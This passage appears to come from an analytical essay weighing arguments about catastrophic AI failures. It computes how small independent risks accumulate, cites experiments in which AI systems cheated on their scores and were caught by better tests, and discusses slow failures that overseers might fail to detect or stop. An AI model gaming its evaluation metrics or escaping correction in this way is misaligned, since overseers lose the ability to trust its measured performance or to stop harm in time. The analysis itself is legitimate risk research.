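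Small risks can also add up. Suppose 1,000 illegible failures occur over several decades, and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

Defenders therefore have to show that the number of such failures multiplied by the risk from each is small.

Vaid's experiments and the DeepMind case show that cheating can spread quickly while the usual score improves, but the cheating did little harm and people could detect it with better tests. Critics still need evidence that similar failures occur in systems that control something important, and that these failures go undetected by hidden tests and comparisons with a control group, not just by the usual score.

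For slow failures, critics must show either that no independent measure would detect the harm until it was irreversible, or that people who saw it couldn't stop it. Christiano and Kulveit et al. explain how this could happen, but not how often it would.
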